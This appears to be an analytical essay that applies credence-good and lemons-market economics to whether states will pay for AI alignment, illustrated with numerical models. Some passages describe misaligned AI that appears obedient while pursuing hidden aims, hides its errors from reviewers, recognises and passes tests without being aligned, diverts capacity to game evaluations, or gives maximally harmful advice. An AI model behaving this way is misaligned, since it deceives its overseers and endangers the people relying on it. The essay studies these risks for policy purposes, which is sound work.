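# Alignment as a credence good: whether states will pay for AI safety they cannot verify

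## What a buyer of AI can and cannot observe about alignment

A credence good is a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example, because a driver whose car runs again still does not know whether it needed the new gearbox on the bill. Economists have studied such goods since the 1970s, mostly in car repair and medicine, and AI alignment may be another. An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals that its principal (the person or body it acts for) intends, even when nobody is watching and in situations nobody tested. Developers train a neural network on large amounts of data until it behaves acceptably, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and neither they nor their customers can determine its goals simply by inspecting it.

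If alignment is a credence good, a government buying an AI system may be unable to tell whether the system is aligned or only looks aligned. A buyer who cannot see the difference has little reason to pay for alignment. The question is whether states therefore pay too little for it, and whether better evidence would change what they pay.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

The classification comes from a 1970 article by the economist Phillip Nelson, who restated it in *Advertising as Information* (1974). A buyer can judge a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before purchase. The buyer can judge an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after purchase. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. According to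 *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), Darby and Karni's typical example was repair services.

A quality is a credence quality because it is expensive to check. A suspicious driver, for example, can pay a second mechanic to strip the engine and look. A cheaper way of checking can turn a credence quality into an experience or search quality. These categories apply to individual qualities, so one product can have all three kinds. A shopper can read the weight of a can of tuna on the label and learn the taste at lunch, but she will probably never learn whether the fishing boat spared the dolphins.

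*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two slightly different senses in which economists use the term "credence good". In the first, buyers don't know what they need but notice the benefit of what they get, as patients do. In the second, buyers know exactly what they want but observe neither what they get nor the good it does them, as with organic food or low-emission electricity. Alignment partly fits both. A state knows that it wants an aligned system, but it doesn't know how much safety work a given system needs, so it depends on a seller with more expertise, as a driver depends on a mechanic.

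A state buying AI is less able than a driver at a garage to detect undertreatment, the economists' term for a seller supplying a cheap remedy that leaves the buyer's problem unsolved. The driver finds out quickly because the car still does not run. An AI developer would be undertreating if it trained away the visible signs of misbehaviour and left the cause in place, but the system may run well for years.

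Nelson's work on advertising shows why a seller's claims cannot make up for what a buyer is unable to observe. For experience qualities, he argued, the buyer's main control over the seller is the choice of whether to buy again. That control is enough to keep the seller's advertising honest if either of two conditions holds: buyers' belief in the claim adds nothing to the seller's profit on first sales, or the seller can make the claim true at no cost. "This system is aligned" meets neither condition. Believing the claim makes a state more likely to sign the first contract, and making it true takes money and time. The claim is closer to Nelson's example of a stomach remedy advertised as the most soothing. The maker has a reason to say so even if the remedy is the least soothing available.

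### Alignment and apparent obedience

Part of the difficulty is that people use "alignment" to mean both apparent obedience and actual alignment. Apparent obedience is behaviour that looks aligned in every case observed so far, whatever produces it. Actual alignment also covers the cases nobody has observed.

A ministry might use two AI systems for a year to draft contracts and sort reports. One pursues the goals its users intend. The other learned a different aim in training, such as earning good ratings from its reviewers, and all year the best way to earn them has been to serve the ministry well. The two systems' logs could be identical. The ministry cannot tell the systems apart by reading the logs until the two aims lead to different behavior, for instance when the second system can hide a serious mistake from its reviewer.

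Visible misbehaviour can also mislead a buyer about which system is misaligned. An aligned system can end the year with a worse record than a misaligned one because it misread an instruction, or because it reported an error of its own that the misaligned system would have kept quiet about.

Still, a buyer can observe a good deal about alignment, which is partly an experience good and partly a credence good. A system that ignores instructions, flatters its users, invents sources or changes files it was told to leave alone will do some of this in front of the people who work with it, and they will notice within weeks. The state can then complain, pay less or change supplier, just as Nelson's shopper stops buying a brand of tuna. The state can check search qualities, such as price and speed, before it buys.

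Buyers cannot fully observe even the everyday part. In *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint about firms that sell AI services to ordinary users, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) point out that users often cannot verify correctness even after use, because a fluent answer may contain made-up citations and a program may fail only in unusual cases. They credit the underlying idea to experiments that Biermann and colleagues published in 2022. The preprint is about reliability, or how often the output is right, and a system can be unreliable without having any unintended goal. But users who miss plain errors will also miss some disobedience.

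The credence part of alignment is how a system behaves in situations that are rare, unwatched or very high-stakes, and each of these features makes that behaviour hard to verify for a different reason. With rare situations, the problem is statistical. If a system has handled 1,000 situations without a failure, an observer can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above roughly 0.3 per cent in similar situations. That record is useful, but it provides almost no evidence about how the system would behave in a border crisis or if ordered to help design its successor, since it may include no examples of either.

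It is hard to sample how an AI system behaves when unwatched, because sampling its behaviour means watching it. A state can log everything and read some of the logs. It can also stage tests, but these may mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). When the stakes are high, the buyer may also learn too late. It finds out how a system behaves with control of a power grid, for example, by giving it that control, so it discovers a failure only when the damage occurs. Buying a different system next time is a poor remedy for a loss of that size.

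How much of alignment is a credence good therefore depends on the use. When a tax office has a model summarise letters and a clerk checks each summary, alignment is close to an experience good. When a military command lets a system run cyber operations too fast for any officer to follow, most of what matters about alignment consists of credence qualities. The more a state delegates, the less it can learn from its own experience about what it has bought.

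### Customer and sponsor

A state can buy AI as a customer, by licensing or commissioning a system from a laboratory (a company or institute that trains advanced models). It can also buy as a sponsor, by funding its own project in a national laboratory or with contractors it directs.

The customer sees only the product, the price and whatever documents the laboratory chooses or is contractually obliged to share. Its leverage is that it can switch to another supplier, if there is one.

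The sponsor can observe the work more closely. It can demand the training records, question the engineers and order another three months of testing, so it sees much of the effort. This resembles what credence-good theory calls treatment verifiability, where the buyer can see which service was delivered but not whether it was the one needed. However, the sponsor cannot leave without writing off the project. It also still faces something like a seller, because the project's managers know more than the minister does and want next year's budget.

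Neither the sponsor nor the laboratory can observe alignment directly. Their engineers look at the same kind of network and have the same trouble interpreting it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that safety may turn out to be extremely hard to measure even for people who understand the technical details, and that a developer who is overconfident about its own system may underinvest in reducing the risk. The seller of an AI system may therefore be guessing too, though with more information than the buyer, whereas a mechanic selling a repair at least knows whether the car needs it.

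To get aligned AI, a state spends money, accepts delay and gives up some capability. Askell and her two co-authors, all at OpenAI when they wrote, listed the same kinds of sacrifice for companies. Companies spend money on data, testing and research. They take longer because effort spent on safety could have gone into building a less constrained system sooner. The paper's example of lost performance is a speed limit on self-driving cars. Askell and her co-authors also include the revenue a company loses when it declines to build something, such as a certain kind of facial recognition.

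A state can probably fund a safety team more easily than it can accept that a rival will have a comparable system six months earlier, or that its own system must wait for a human to approve each action. So a large safety budget is weak evidence that a state will sacrifice much for alignment, since money may be what it minds giving up least. How much a state loses by delaying is disputed. Askell and colleagues assume that the first mover has a moderate advantage, but they cite work which finds that late movers often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that held between states, a state would lose little by waiting.

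### Why hidden quality can drive out the good

The argument that hidden quality lowers what buyers pay comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), an article about used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). After owning a car for some time, a seller has a good idea whether it is sound, but a buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for owners of good cars, so they don't sell.

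The same mechanism applies to AI systems. Suppose a state values an aligned system at 100 and a misaligned one at 40, since a misaligned system still does useful work until it fails. The seller of an aligned system will accept no less than 80, and the seller of a misaligned one no less than 30. Both sales would be worth making, because the buyer and seller would share a gain of 20 on the aligned system and 10 on the misaligned one.

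Now suppose that the state cannot tell aligned systems from misaligned ones and knows only that half of those on offer are aligned. A random system is worth 70 on average (half of 100 plus half of 40), so the state offers at most 70. The seller of an aligned system needs 80 and leaves. The state realizes that only misaligned systems remain and lowers its offer, and one sells for between 30 and 40. The state ends up with a system it has every reason to think is misaligned, although it and the seller of an aligned system would both gladly have traded at 90.

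The outcome depends on *q*, the share of systems that are aligned. A random system is worth 40 + 60*q* to the state, and the aligned seller stays in the market only if that value reaches 80, which requires *q* to be at least two thirds. Even then, the aligned seller may leave if the state is the only buyer and sets the price. Such a state can offer 80 and buy any system it meets, aligned or misaligned, for an average gain of 60*q* − 40. Or it can offer 30, which only misaligned sellers accept, and gain 10 whenever it meets one, for an average gain of 10(1 − *q*). Offering 80 gains more only when *q* exceeds five sevenths, about 71 per cent.

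When there are many grades of quality, the market can collapse completely. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers, who can't judge the quality of individual cars, value quality at one and a half times as much. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*. Buyers therefore refuse at every price, and no cars sell even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

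With AI, the state rarely knows *q*, the share of systems that are aligned, and its estimate can be too high or too low. A trusting state that believes 90 per cent of systems are aligned will pay up to 94 for one and be satisfied. Hidden quality therefore does not always lower the price, but it does remove the price difference between an aligned system and one that merely seems aligned, and that difference is the reward for alignment. If a laboratory can build an aligned system for 80 or a misaligned one for 30, and the state pays 70 for either, the laboratory loses 10 on the aligned system and makes 40 on the misaligned one. Economists call this temptation to skimp on effort that the buyer cannot observe moral hazard. It does not require many sellers and can arise in a single state project with a single team.

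The example also assumes that sellers know what they are selling. Akerlof noted that if both sides hold the same estimates of each car's quality, trade goes ahead as normal. A laboratory that could not tell which kind of system it had would accept 55, the average of 80 and 30, and the state would still pay up to 70, so there would be a deal. But shared ignorance would remove the reward for alignment. If the laboratory raised the chance that its system was aligned from 50 to 60 per cent, the system would be worth 76 to the state instead of 70, and the laboratory would collect the extra 6 only if it could show the improvement.

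### The claim in steps

Put together, the claim under examination runs as follows:

1. A state cannot reliably tell an aligned AI system from one that is only apparently obedient.
2. It therefore pays much the same for both, in money, delay and capability given up, so a laboratory or project that does more for safety gains little by it.
3. Laboratories and projects therefore supply less safety than the state would want if it could see what it was getting.
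4. Nobody sees the shortfall until a system fails in a situation that matters, when the loss may be beyond repair.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made an early version of most of this argument about companies and their customers, among whom they count public institutions. They argue that people who did not build a complex AI system will struggle to learn how safe it is, just as airline passengers cannot evaluate aviation software. Customers who cannot assess the risk cannot adjust what they are willing to pay, and are poorly placed to press a company that invests too little in safety. They could wait to see which products fail, but that would expose them and the public to the failures, some of which may be irreversible. The argument about states extends this reasoning to a buyer that also sponsors projects, gives up time and strategic advantage as well as money, and writes the rules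 that others must follow.

Askell and colleagues name three outside pressures that normally make companies careful: the market, liability law and regulation. A private laboratory that sells to a state still faces some of each. A state's own project may have no domestic competitors for its funding, no regulator has power over the government that pays for it, and the courts may never see what it does. But a state can obtain things by law that no ordinary customer can, such as access to training records, and it bears the harm to its own citizens, which a company may ignore.

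Each step can also fail. Step 1 weakens with every test that separates alignment from apparent obedience. Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone, because credence-good markets can work well under certain conditions, including a liability rule that holds the seller responsible for an unsolved problem. Step 3 assumes that developers do only what somebody pays for. Askell and colleagues made this assumption as a kind of worst case but said they did not believe it, since the people who run and staff AI companies care about what their products do. Scientists and officials on a state project presumably care too. Step 4 is strongest for rare and serious misconduct, and weakest where small failures give warning first.

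States may also underpay for alignment for reasons other than hidden quality. Some of the harm from a misaligned system would fall on other countries, and a government that puts its own citizens first will not fully count that harm. A government in a race may know that its system may be misaligned and still prefer it now to a better one later.

These explanations have different consequences for policy. If hidden quality is the only problem, a state with a perfect test will offer up to 100 for an aligned system, the seller who needs 80 will return to the market, and the misaligned system will sell for no more than 40. But suppose the aligned system takes longer to build and the state, with a rival close behind, puts the cost of the delay at 25. The aligned system is then worth only 75 to the state, less than the 80 its seller needs, so the state buys the misaligned system even though it knows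 which system is aligned.

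## Economic models of markets with hidden quality

People who know nothing about engines get honest repairs every day, although the lemons argument suggests they should get bad ones. Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out the conditions under which a buyer's ignorance does no harm, and a state buying AI meets only some of them.

### How an ignorant buyer can get an honest repair

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a customer has either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment fixes, or a major one, which only an expensive treatment fixes. He knows the odds but not which problem he has. The seller posts a price for each treatment, examines the customer to learn which one he needs, then provides a treatment and bills him. Afterwards the customer knows only whether the problem is gone.

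The seller can cheat by undertreating, by overtreating (supplying the expensive treatment when the cheap one would have been enough), or by overcharging (supplying the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one). The customer notices only undertreatment.

Suppose an adjustment costs a garage 20, a new engine costs it 60, and a working car is worth 100 to its owner. Half of the broken cars need a new engine, and the rest need only an adjustment. The driver can see which repair the garage did but cannot tell whether he needed it. If the garage charges 30 for an adjustment and 90 for an engine, it earns 10 on an adjustment and 30 on an engine, so it replaces every engine. If it charges 50 and 70, it earns more on adjustments and never replaces an engine. At 30 and 70, it earns 10 either way and loses nothing by giving honest advice. Drivers can work out from the price list which garages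 have a reason to cheat, so a garage does best by keeping its margins equal.

Now suppose the driver cannot see which repair the garage did, but the law requires the garage to fix the car. A garage with two prices would always bill for the more expensive repair. Drivers expect this and look only at the higher price, and competition pushes garages towards a single price for every repair, here the average cost of 40. With a single price, the garage cannot overcharge, and fitting an unnecessary engine would cost it 40 more and bring in no extra revenue.

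Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the market treats every customer properly if customers are alike, if each must buy from the seller who examined him, and if either customers can verify which treatment they received or sellers are liable for treatment that doesn't fix the problem. Hidden quality alone is therefore not enough to explain cheating.

With neither verifiability nor liability, the garage adjusts every car and bills for a new engine. Drivers expect this, so they pay at most 50 for an even chance of a working car worth 100. Half of them leave with a car that does not run. If 85 per cent of cars needed a new engine, an adjustment would be worth only 15 on average, which is less than it costs, and the market would close. Honest repairs would have produced an average gain of 46 per car in that case.

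For AI, the adjustment corresponds to routine safety training, the new engine to a much longer programme of work on a particular system, and the share of cars that need an engine to the chance that routine training is not enough. Without verifiability or liability, a state that thinks alignment is probably hard should not buy. A state that thinks it is probably easy will buy and get routine training, whether or not its system needed more.

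Real markets often don't meet these conditions. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment.

### Whether a state meets the conditions

Customers have to be alike because a seller with market power can otherwise gain by treating them differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a monopolist whose customers differ in their risk of a major problem advises the low-risk ones honestly and sells the others the expensive treatment without a proper diagnosis. When customers differ in how much they value a cure, the monopolist undertreats some of them instead. States differ in both respects, but this condition probably matters least for AI, since a laboratory sells much the same system to many customers and tailors it less than a doctor tailors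 a treatment. The condition holds automatically for a state that sponsors its own project, because there is only one buyer.

States are more firmly committed to their suppliers than drivers are to a garage. A state that sponsors its own project cannot easily leave it, and one that buys from a laboratory can seldom get a full second opinion, because the laboratory controls access to the system and its training records. But the seller must also be committed, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer define as providing the service at the price posted in advance. A laboratory that discovers halfway through that its system needs another year of safety work will probably ask for more money, and a state that has already spent most of its budget will find it hard to refuse.

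A sponsor can verify the treatment by watching the work, but a customer can do so only if its contract gives it access to the records. Verification only stops the developer from billing for work it did not do. To stop the developer from choosing too little work, the margins must be equal, and a state would find that hard to arrange because the margin includes everything the developer gives up. Suppose a quick safety programme and a thorough one both pay 10 above cost, but the thorough one takes six months longer, and the developer could have earned 25 in that time. Its real margins are then 10 and minus 15, so it has a reason to conclude that the quick programme is enough. Managers inside a state project have the same incentive if ministers promote those who launch on time.

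The theory also requires margins to be exactly equal, since even the smallest difference leads the seller in the model to give every customer the same treatment. Real engineers have other motives, so a small difference may matter less in practice. But when Dulleck and colleagues tested the model on 936 people in a laboratory, liability had a crucial effect and verifiability only a minor one. Being able to watch the work may therefore help a sponsor less than the theory suggests.

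Liability is the remaining condition, and the one a state is least likely to meet. It works for a garage because the driver can see and prove that his car does not run, and the garage can afford to fix it. A hidden goal in an AI system may not show for years, and when it does, the laboratory can blame the way the state used the system.

Even if courts are fast and fair, a laboratory may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose that skipping a safety programme saves it 40 and raises the chance of a disaster costing 10,000 by one percentage point. The expected harm is 100, so skipping the programme is a net loss to society. But if the laboratory is worth only 1,000, its expected damages are 10, and it gains 30 by skipping the programme. Awarding ten times the damages would not change this, because the laboratory could still pay only 1,000. No award can repair a catastrophe either. A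 state that sponsors its own project cannot use liability at all, because it would have to sue itself.

Liability can still deal with failures that are small, frequent and easy to prove. A state can withhold payment under a contract when a system deletes files or invents sources, but this doesn't cover rare, serious failures.

### When the laboratory does not know either

The comparison between an AI laboratory and a garage is weakest in what the seller knows. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the seller can learn the customer's problem just by examining him. In a footnote, they set aside sellers of unknown ability and sellers whose diagnostic effort the buyer cannot observe, because these problems are not specific to credence goods. Both problems are central for AI, because the laboratory may not know whether its system is safe either.

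In the lemons argument, good sellers leave the market because they know their goods are worth more than the average price, a process economists call adverse selection. The argument is weaker when the laboratory knows as little as the state about how safe its system is. But in practice the laboratory knows how many tests it ran, how often it retrained the system after a bad result, and which worrying signs it did not follow up, so some adverse selection probably remains.

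Moral hazard does not depend on what the seller knows about the finished system. Suppose again that an aligned system is worth 100 to the state and a misaligned one 40. Extra safety work that raises the chance of an aligned system from 50 to 60 per cent is then worth 6 to the state, and it costs the laboratory 3. Neither side can observe whether the work succeeded, but every aligned system passes a particular test, and the state offers a bonus for passing.

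If no misaligned system can pass the test, the extra work raises the laboratory's chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, and a bonus of 30 covers its cost. If half of misaligned systems pass (a false-pass rate of 50 per cent), the work raises the chance by only five points, and the bonus has to be 60. At a false-pass rate of 90 per cent, the bonus has to be 300, three times the value of an aligned system. The state could recover the money by charging a deposit in advance, but the deposit would have to exceed 200. A large bonus also gives the laboratory a strong reason to train the system to pass the test by the cheapest means, which would raise the false-pass rate further.

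The laboratory may also prefer not to know whether its system is aligned. If it investigates and finds that the system is aligned, it cannot prove this and so cannot raise its price. If it finds a hidden goal, it must repair the system at its own expense, admit the fault or conceal it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer treat a seller's costly and unobservable effort at diagnosis as a separate moral hazard problem. A state that wants a laboratory to look for hidden goals would have to pay for the search regardless of the result, and would still have to check that the laboratory had searched properly.

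A car engine has no stake in the mechanic's diagnosis, but a misaligned AI system might act on information about its own aims that neither the laboratory nor the state has, and it might conceal that information. A bonus or a lawsuit gives the laboratory a reason to search harder, but it gives the system no reason to reveal what it is hiding.

### When buyers cannot read a truthful certificate

Zhang and colleagues model how certification, the obvious remedy if moral hazard is the main problem, can fail even when every certificate is true. Certificates are meant to let buyers reward good systems. In the model, two firms each decide whether to offer a reliable or an unreliable AI service. The reliable service makes fewer errors, but it is slower and costs more to supply. Its maker can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it, and the others see only a slower product.

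When one firm is reliable and the other is not, the reliable firm's market share is

(3*t* + *λv* − *ℓ* − *c*) / 6*t*

where *v* is the value of the reliability gain to a user, *λ* the fraction of users who understand the certificate, *ℓ* the penalty for slowness and *c* the extra cost of serving each user. The letter *t* measures how strongly users prefer one firm for reasons other than quality, such as a familiar interface.

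Suppose *t* is 2, *c* is 1, the slowness penalty is 2 and the reliability gain is 10, and the firm buys no certification beyond what users already understand. A reliable service is then worth 7 more per user than an unreliable one, after its extra cost and slowness. The reliable firm's share is (6 + 1 − 2 − 1) / 12, or one third, if 10 per cent of users understand the certificate, and (6 + 5 − 2 − 1) / 12, or two thirds, if 50 per cent do. At 10 per cent, the reliable firm also has to charge less than its rival, 2.33 against 2.67.

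Whether any firm would build the reliable service depends on profits. In a market of size 1, each firm earns a profit of 1 when both are unreliable.

| Users who understand the certificate | Reliable firm's market share | Reliable firm's profit before development costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | one third | 0.44 |
| 30% | one half | 1.00 |
| 50% | two thirds | 1.78 |

At 10 per cent, a firm that switched to the reliable service would lose more than half its profit even if developing it cost nothing, so the only stable outcome is for both firms to stay unreliable. Society would be better off with one reliable and one unreliable firm as long as development cost less than about 2.28. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. It arises because every user of the reliable service benefits from it, but only those who understand the certificate pay for the benefit.

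Better understanding does not necessarily remove the trap. At 50 per cent, a firm will develop the reliable service only if that costs less than about 0.78, but society would gain at any cost up to about 4.61, so firms do not make improvements that cost between those amounts. This matters for alignment because the safety work that states most need may also be the most expensive.

Zhang and colleagues compare three remedies. Certification works by informing buyers, and in the example more than 30 per cent of them must be informed before a firm gains anything by being reliable. Liability works by raising the costs of unreliable firms, so it does not depend on informed buyers. If an unreliable firm expected to pay damages of more than 2 per user, a firm would gain by becoming reliable even with only 10 per cent of buyers informed, provided that development was cheap enough. A minimum standard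 bans the unreliable service. In the example this benefits society if each firm's development cost is below 3.5, but firms would lose money, and might close, if the cost was above 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour minimum standards where errors are costly almost everywhere and hard to detect, as in medicine, but not for casual drafting. They also suggest reducing the liability of firms that pass an audit.

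A state should have advantages over a crowd of users, because one competent office can read certificates for every ministry and the state can cover a development cost that no single user would pay. But the people who understand a certificate may work in a technical institute, while a cabinet that sees only speed and price decides what to buy. In that case the understanding fraction is effectively small, however good the institute is. Zhang and colleagues also assume that somebody can issue a truthful certificate. For alignment, this would need a test with a low false-pass rate, so certification could fail earlier than it does in their model.

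Buyers do reward safety when accidents cost them money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The firms, not the provider, bear the cost of accidents. Both can pay for safety training, but the provider's training improves the system for every firm. Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because cutting accident costs wins customers from rivals. The provider may invest too little, even though the firms together would pay for more, because it bargains with each firm separately over its fee and receives only part of what its safety work is worth.

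In Tsoy's model, audits of the provider, minimum standards, fines and subsidies never reduce total safety and often increase it, although strict rules can drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies to the provider could directly make up for the missing payment.

Ministries that license the same system are like Tsoy's firms. Each may test the system for its own purposes, but none has much reason to pay the laboratory for work that benefits them all. A single contract for the whole government, or for several allied governments, would remove much of this underfunding. Tsoy's finding about competition applies less well to states. The firms in the model spend on safety because accidents promptly raise their costs, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. Competition between states would reward safety in the same way only if unsafe systems failed visibly and often.

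### Paying auditors of unknown quality

Tsoy also assumes that the regulator can design a proper audit and enforce the rules perfectly. But a state may be no better able to judge an audit than the AI system itself, which would make the audit a second credence good. Bova et al. (2024) model a government in this position in *Both eyes open*. In the model, good auditors invest in staff and tools and catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while poor auditors invest nothing and catch none. The investment leaves a good auditor one unit of payoff worse off than a poor one. A flat fee would not close this gap, because poor auditors would collect it too.

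One apparent solution is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. The alternative is to pay every auditor and withdraw the payment if evidence emerges that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table gives an auditor's profit per company under each scheme when the payment is 1.2, the figure Bova et al. use.

| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Withdrawable payment: good auditor | Withdrawable payment: poor auditor |
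|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the auditor is good | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row matters most because companies in the model can see how good their auditor is and adjust to it. They behave safely when they have a good auditor, so that auditor catches nothing and earns no bounty, and raising the bounty does not help. The withdrawable payment rewards a good auditor for deterring misconduct and leaves a poor one with nothing.

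Bova et al. then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy whichever of their peers earned most. Under bounties, auditors stopped investing, and companies stayed unsafe in the cases where society would have preferred safety. Under withdrawable payments, many auditors invested. Others did not, partly because poor auditors earn more than good ones if companies have become safe out of habit (the table's first row). The auditors then grow careless, and unsafe companies can return. Deterrence also slows down some companies whose work carries little risk.

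A state can use this result when it regulates private laboratories or buys from them, but the scheme depends on the state finding out about missed failures. If a hidden goal goes undetected for ten years, a poor auditor keeps the payment for ten years, and withdrawing it after a catastrophe would achieve nothing. The scheme suits misconduct that is discovered within months. A state might shorten the wait by giving auditors systems in which it had planted a flaw and withdrawing payment from those who missed it, though this would test auditors only on flaws that somebody thought to plant.

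### When the AI system is the informed party

Payments to laboratories and auditors do not act directly on a misaligned system. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines whether market prices could. In the model, firms hand computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the score from the unauthorised task. The firm's owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity.

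Prices indirectly limit how much capacity an agent diverts. When agents across the economy divert more, firms have fewer useful AI services and want fewer workers to go with them. Wages then fall, which raises the profit from each remaining unit of useful work, so an agent that cares partly about profit diverts less.

The restraint weakens if diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. Pinter cites the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of harm that spreads between firms. In the model, the common loss cuts profits but not the agent's score on the unauthorised task. A 20 per cent chance of losing half of output therefore makes useful work 10 per cent less valuable to the agent but leaves the value of diversion unchanged. Because diversion raises the risk and the risk encourages more diversion, the same economy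 can settle at either a low or a high level of it. Firms in the one-sector version install too much AI capacity because each investor ignores the effect on everyone else. In Pinter's two-sector example, one sector has too little.

Pinter finds that extra verification does not necessarily make people better off if capacity stays the same. When all firms spend more on checking their agents, the agents do more useful work, but wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the gain. A small, coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can make people better off.

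Most of the price discipline would be missing for a state. An army or a tax office earns no profit for its agent to value, and it does not sell into a market whose prices would respond. A state also cannot assume, as the owners in Pinter's model can, that it knows what its agent is trying to achieve. The externality would remain, because part of the risk from a government's AI capacity falls on other countries. States could also pay for verification out of their capacity budgets, but they would have to do this together, and rivals may not. Pinter's estimate that diversion is currently low deserves little weight, because its parameter values came from asking AI models for plausible numbers.

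*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops the assumption that the owner knows the agent's aims. In its model, a designer must decide which patients to treat, with advice from an AI system that knows the truth. The system is either aligned and reports honestly, or misaligned and reports whatever does the most harm. The designer cannot tell which it is, but can choose how much information about the patients to give it.

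The designer gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each patient treated unnecessarily. Records show that 40 per cent of patients need treatment, so without advice the designer does best by treating nobody, for a payoff of zero. The designer then lets the system use an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the system reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report agrees with the records. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6. A designer who weighs these two extremes by their probability should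 use the attribute only if the system is more than 60 per cent likely to be aligned.

Fudenberg and Liang's main result is that the designer can limit the damage, without learning anything about alignment, by limiting the share of cases that the system can influence. Suppose 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the system can use only an attribute that separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest. To get the other 99 per cent treated, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which would contradict the records. It can therefore cause the wrong treatment of at most 1 per cent of patients, and an aligned system can help at most 1 per cent. This protection is weaker when about half of all patients need treatment, because a false report about the larger group can then agree with the records.

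This result applies to states better than most because it requires nothing of the laboratory. A state that doubts its AI system can give up some capability for safety by letting the system influence few decisions and checking its advice against records the state trusts. But Fudenberg and Liang count every wrong treatment as equally bad, whereas some of a state's mistakes would be far worse than others. One decision in a hundred might be whether to retaliate against a supposed missile launch. A state would have to limit how much of the possible harm depends on the system, and in an unprecedented crisis it would have no records to check the advice against.

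Fudenberg and Liang contrast their approach with a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues, in which the owner never reveals whether a task is real or a test. If the system has imperfect memory and the owner can run enough tests, misaligned systems either slip up or behave well to avoid detection, and the owner does as well as if it knew which systems were aligned. Hidden testing would fail against a system that can tell when it is being tested, and it works badly for tasks that a state cannot stage convincingly, such as a war.

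The amount of alignment a state needs depends on how much it delegates. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when an AI system's values differ from its user's, delegating every kind of decision to it requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the system is sufficiently more accurate than the user or can do things the user cannot. A state that spends little on alignment is therefore not necessarily spending too little if it limits the system to narrow tasks. But a state gives up more by limiting delegation when a rival is willing to delegate everything.

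## Models of states in a race, and when evidence changes the decision

A government that turns down alignment work may be choosing sensibly, given what it knows. Better evidence can change its choice, but how good the evidence has to be depends on how much the government would give up to do the work. Rivalry between states means it would give up more, because delay can cause it to lose ground to its rivals.

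### A state with no rival

Suppose a state is about to give an important job to an AI system with a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous failure, which would cost 1,000. A laboratory offers an alignment package of extra training and testing for 50. A real package cuts the chance of disaster to 1 per cent, while a fake one makes the system look more obedient without reducing the risk. The laboratory may not know which kind it is selling.

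A real package saves the state 9 per cent of 1,000, or 90. If the state thinks a package is equally likely to be real or fake, an untested one is worth 45 to it, so it declines to pay 50.

Suppose there is a test that 90 per cent of real packages pass. If 20 per cent of fakes also pass, 45 real packages and 10 fakes pass out of every 100 packages. A package that passes is 82 per cent likely to be real and is worth about 74, so the state buys it. If 80 per cent of fakes pass, a package that passes is worth only about 48, and the state still declines. The break-even false-pass rate is 72 per cent, so at this price even a rather poor test is enough.

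If a rival is close behind, the delay from adopting the package adds to its cost. Suppose the delay adds 35, bringing the total to 85. The state must now be 94 per cent sure that a package is real before it buys, and a pass on the test is strong enough evidence only if fewer than about 5 per cent of fakes pass. That standard is hard to meet when testing for hidden goals, because a system that recognises the test may pass without being aligned. In general, the false-pass rate has to be below 0.9 × (90 − *c*) / *c*, where *c* is the total cost of the package.

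| Total cost of the package | Highest false-pass rate at which a pass persuades the state | Value to the state of a test that no fake passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 18 |
| 60 | 45% | 13.5 |
| 70 | 26% | 9 |
| 80 | 11% | 4.5 |
| 85 | 5% | 2.25 |
| 90 or more | none | 0 |

Rivalry makes the state demand a much better test but makes that test less valuable to it, so a state in a close race has little reason to pay for research into testing. When rivalry is above 90, the state would refuse a package even if it knew the package was real.

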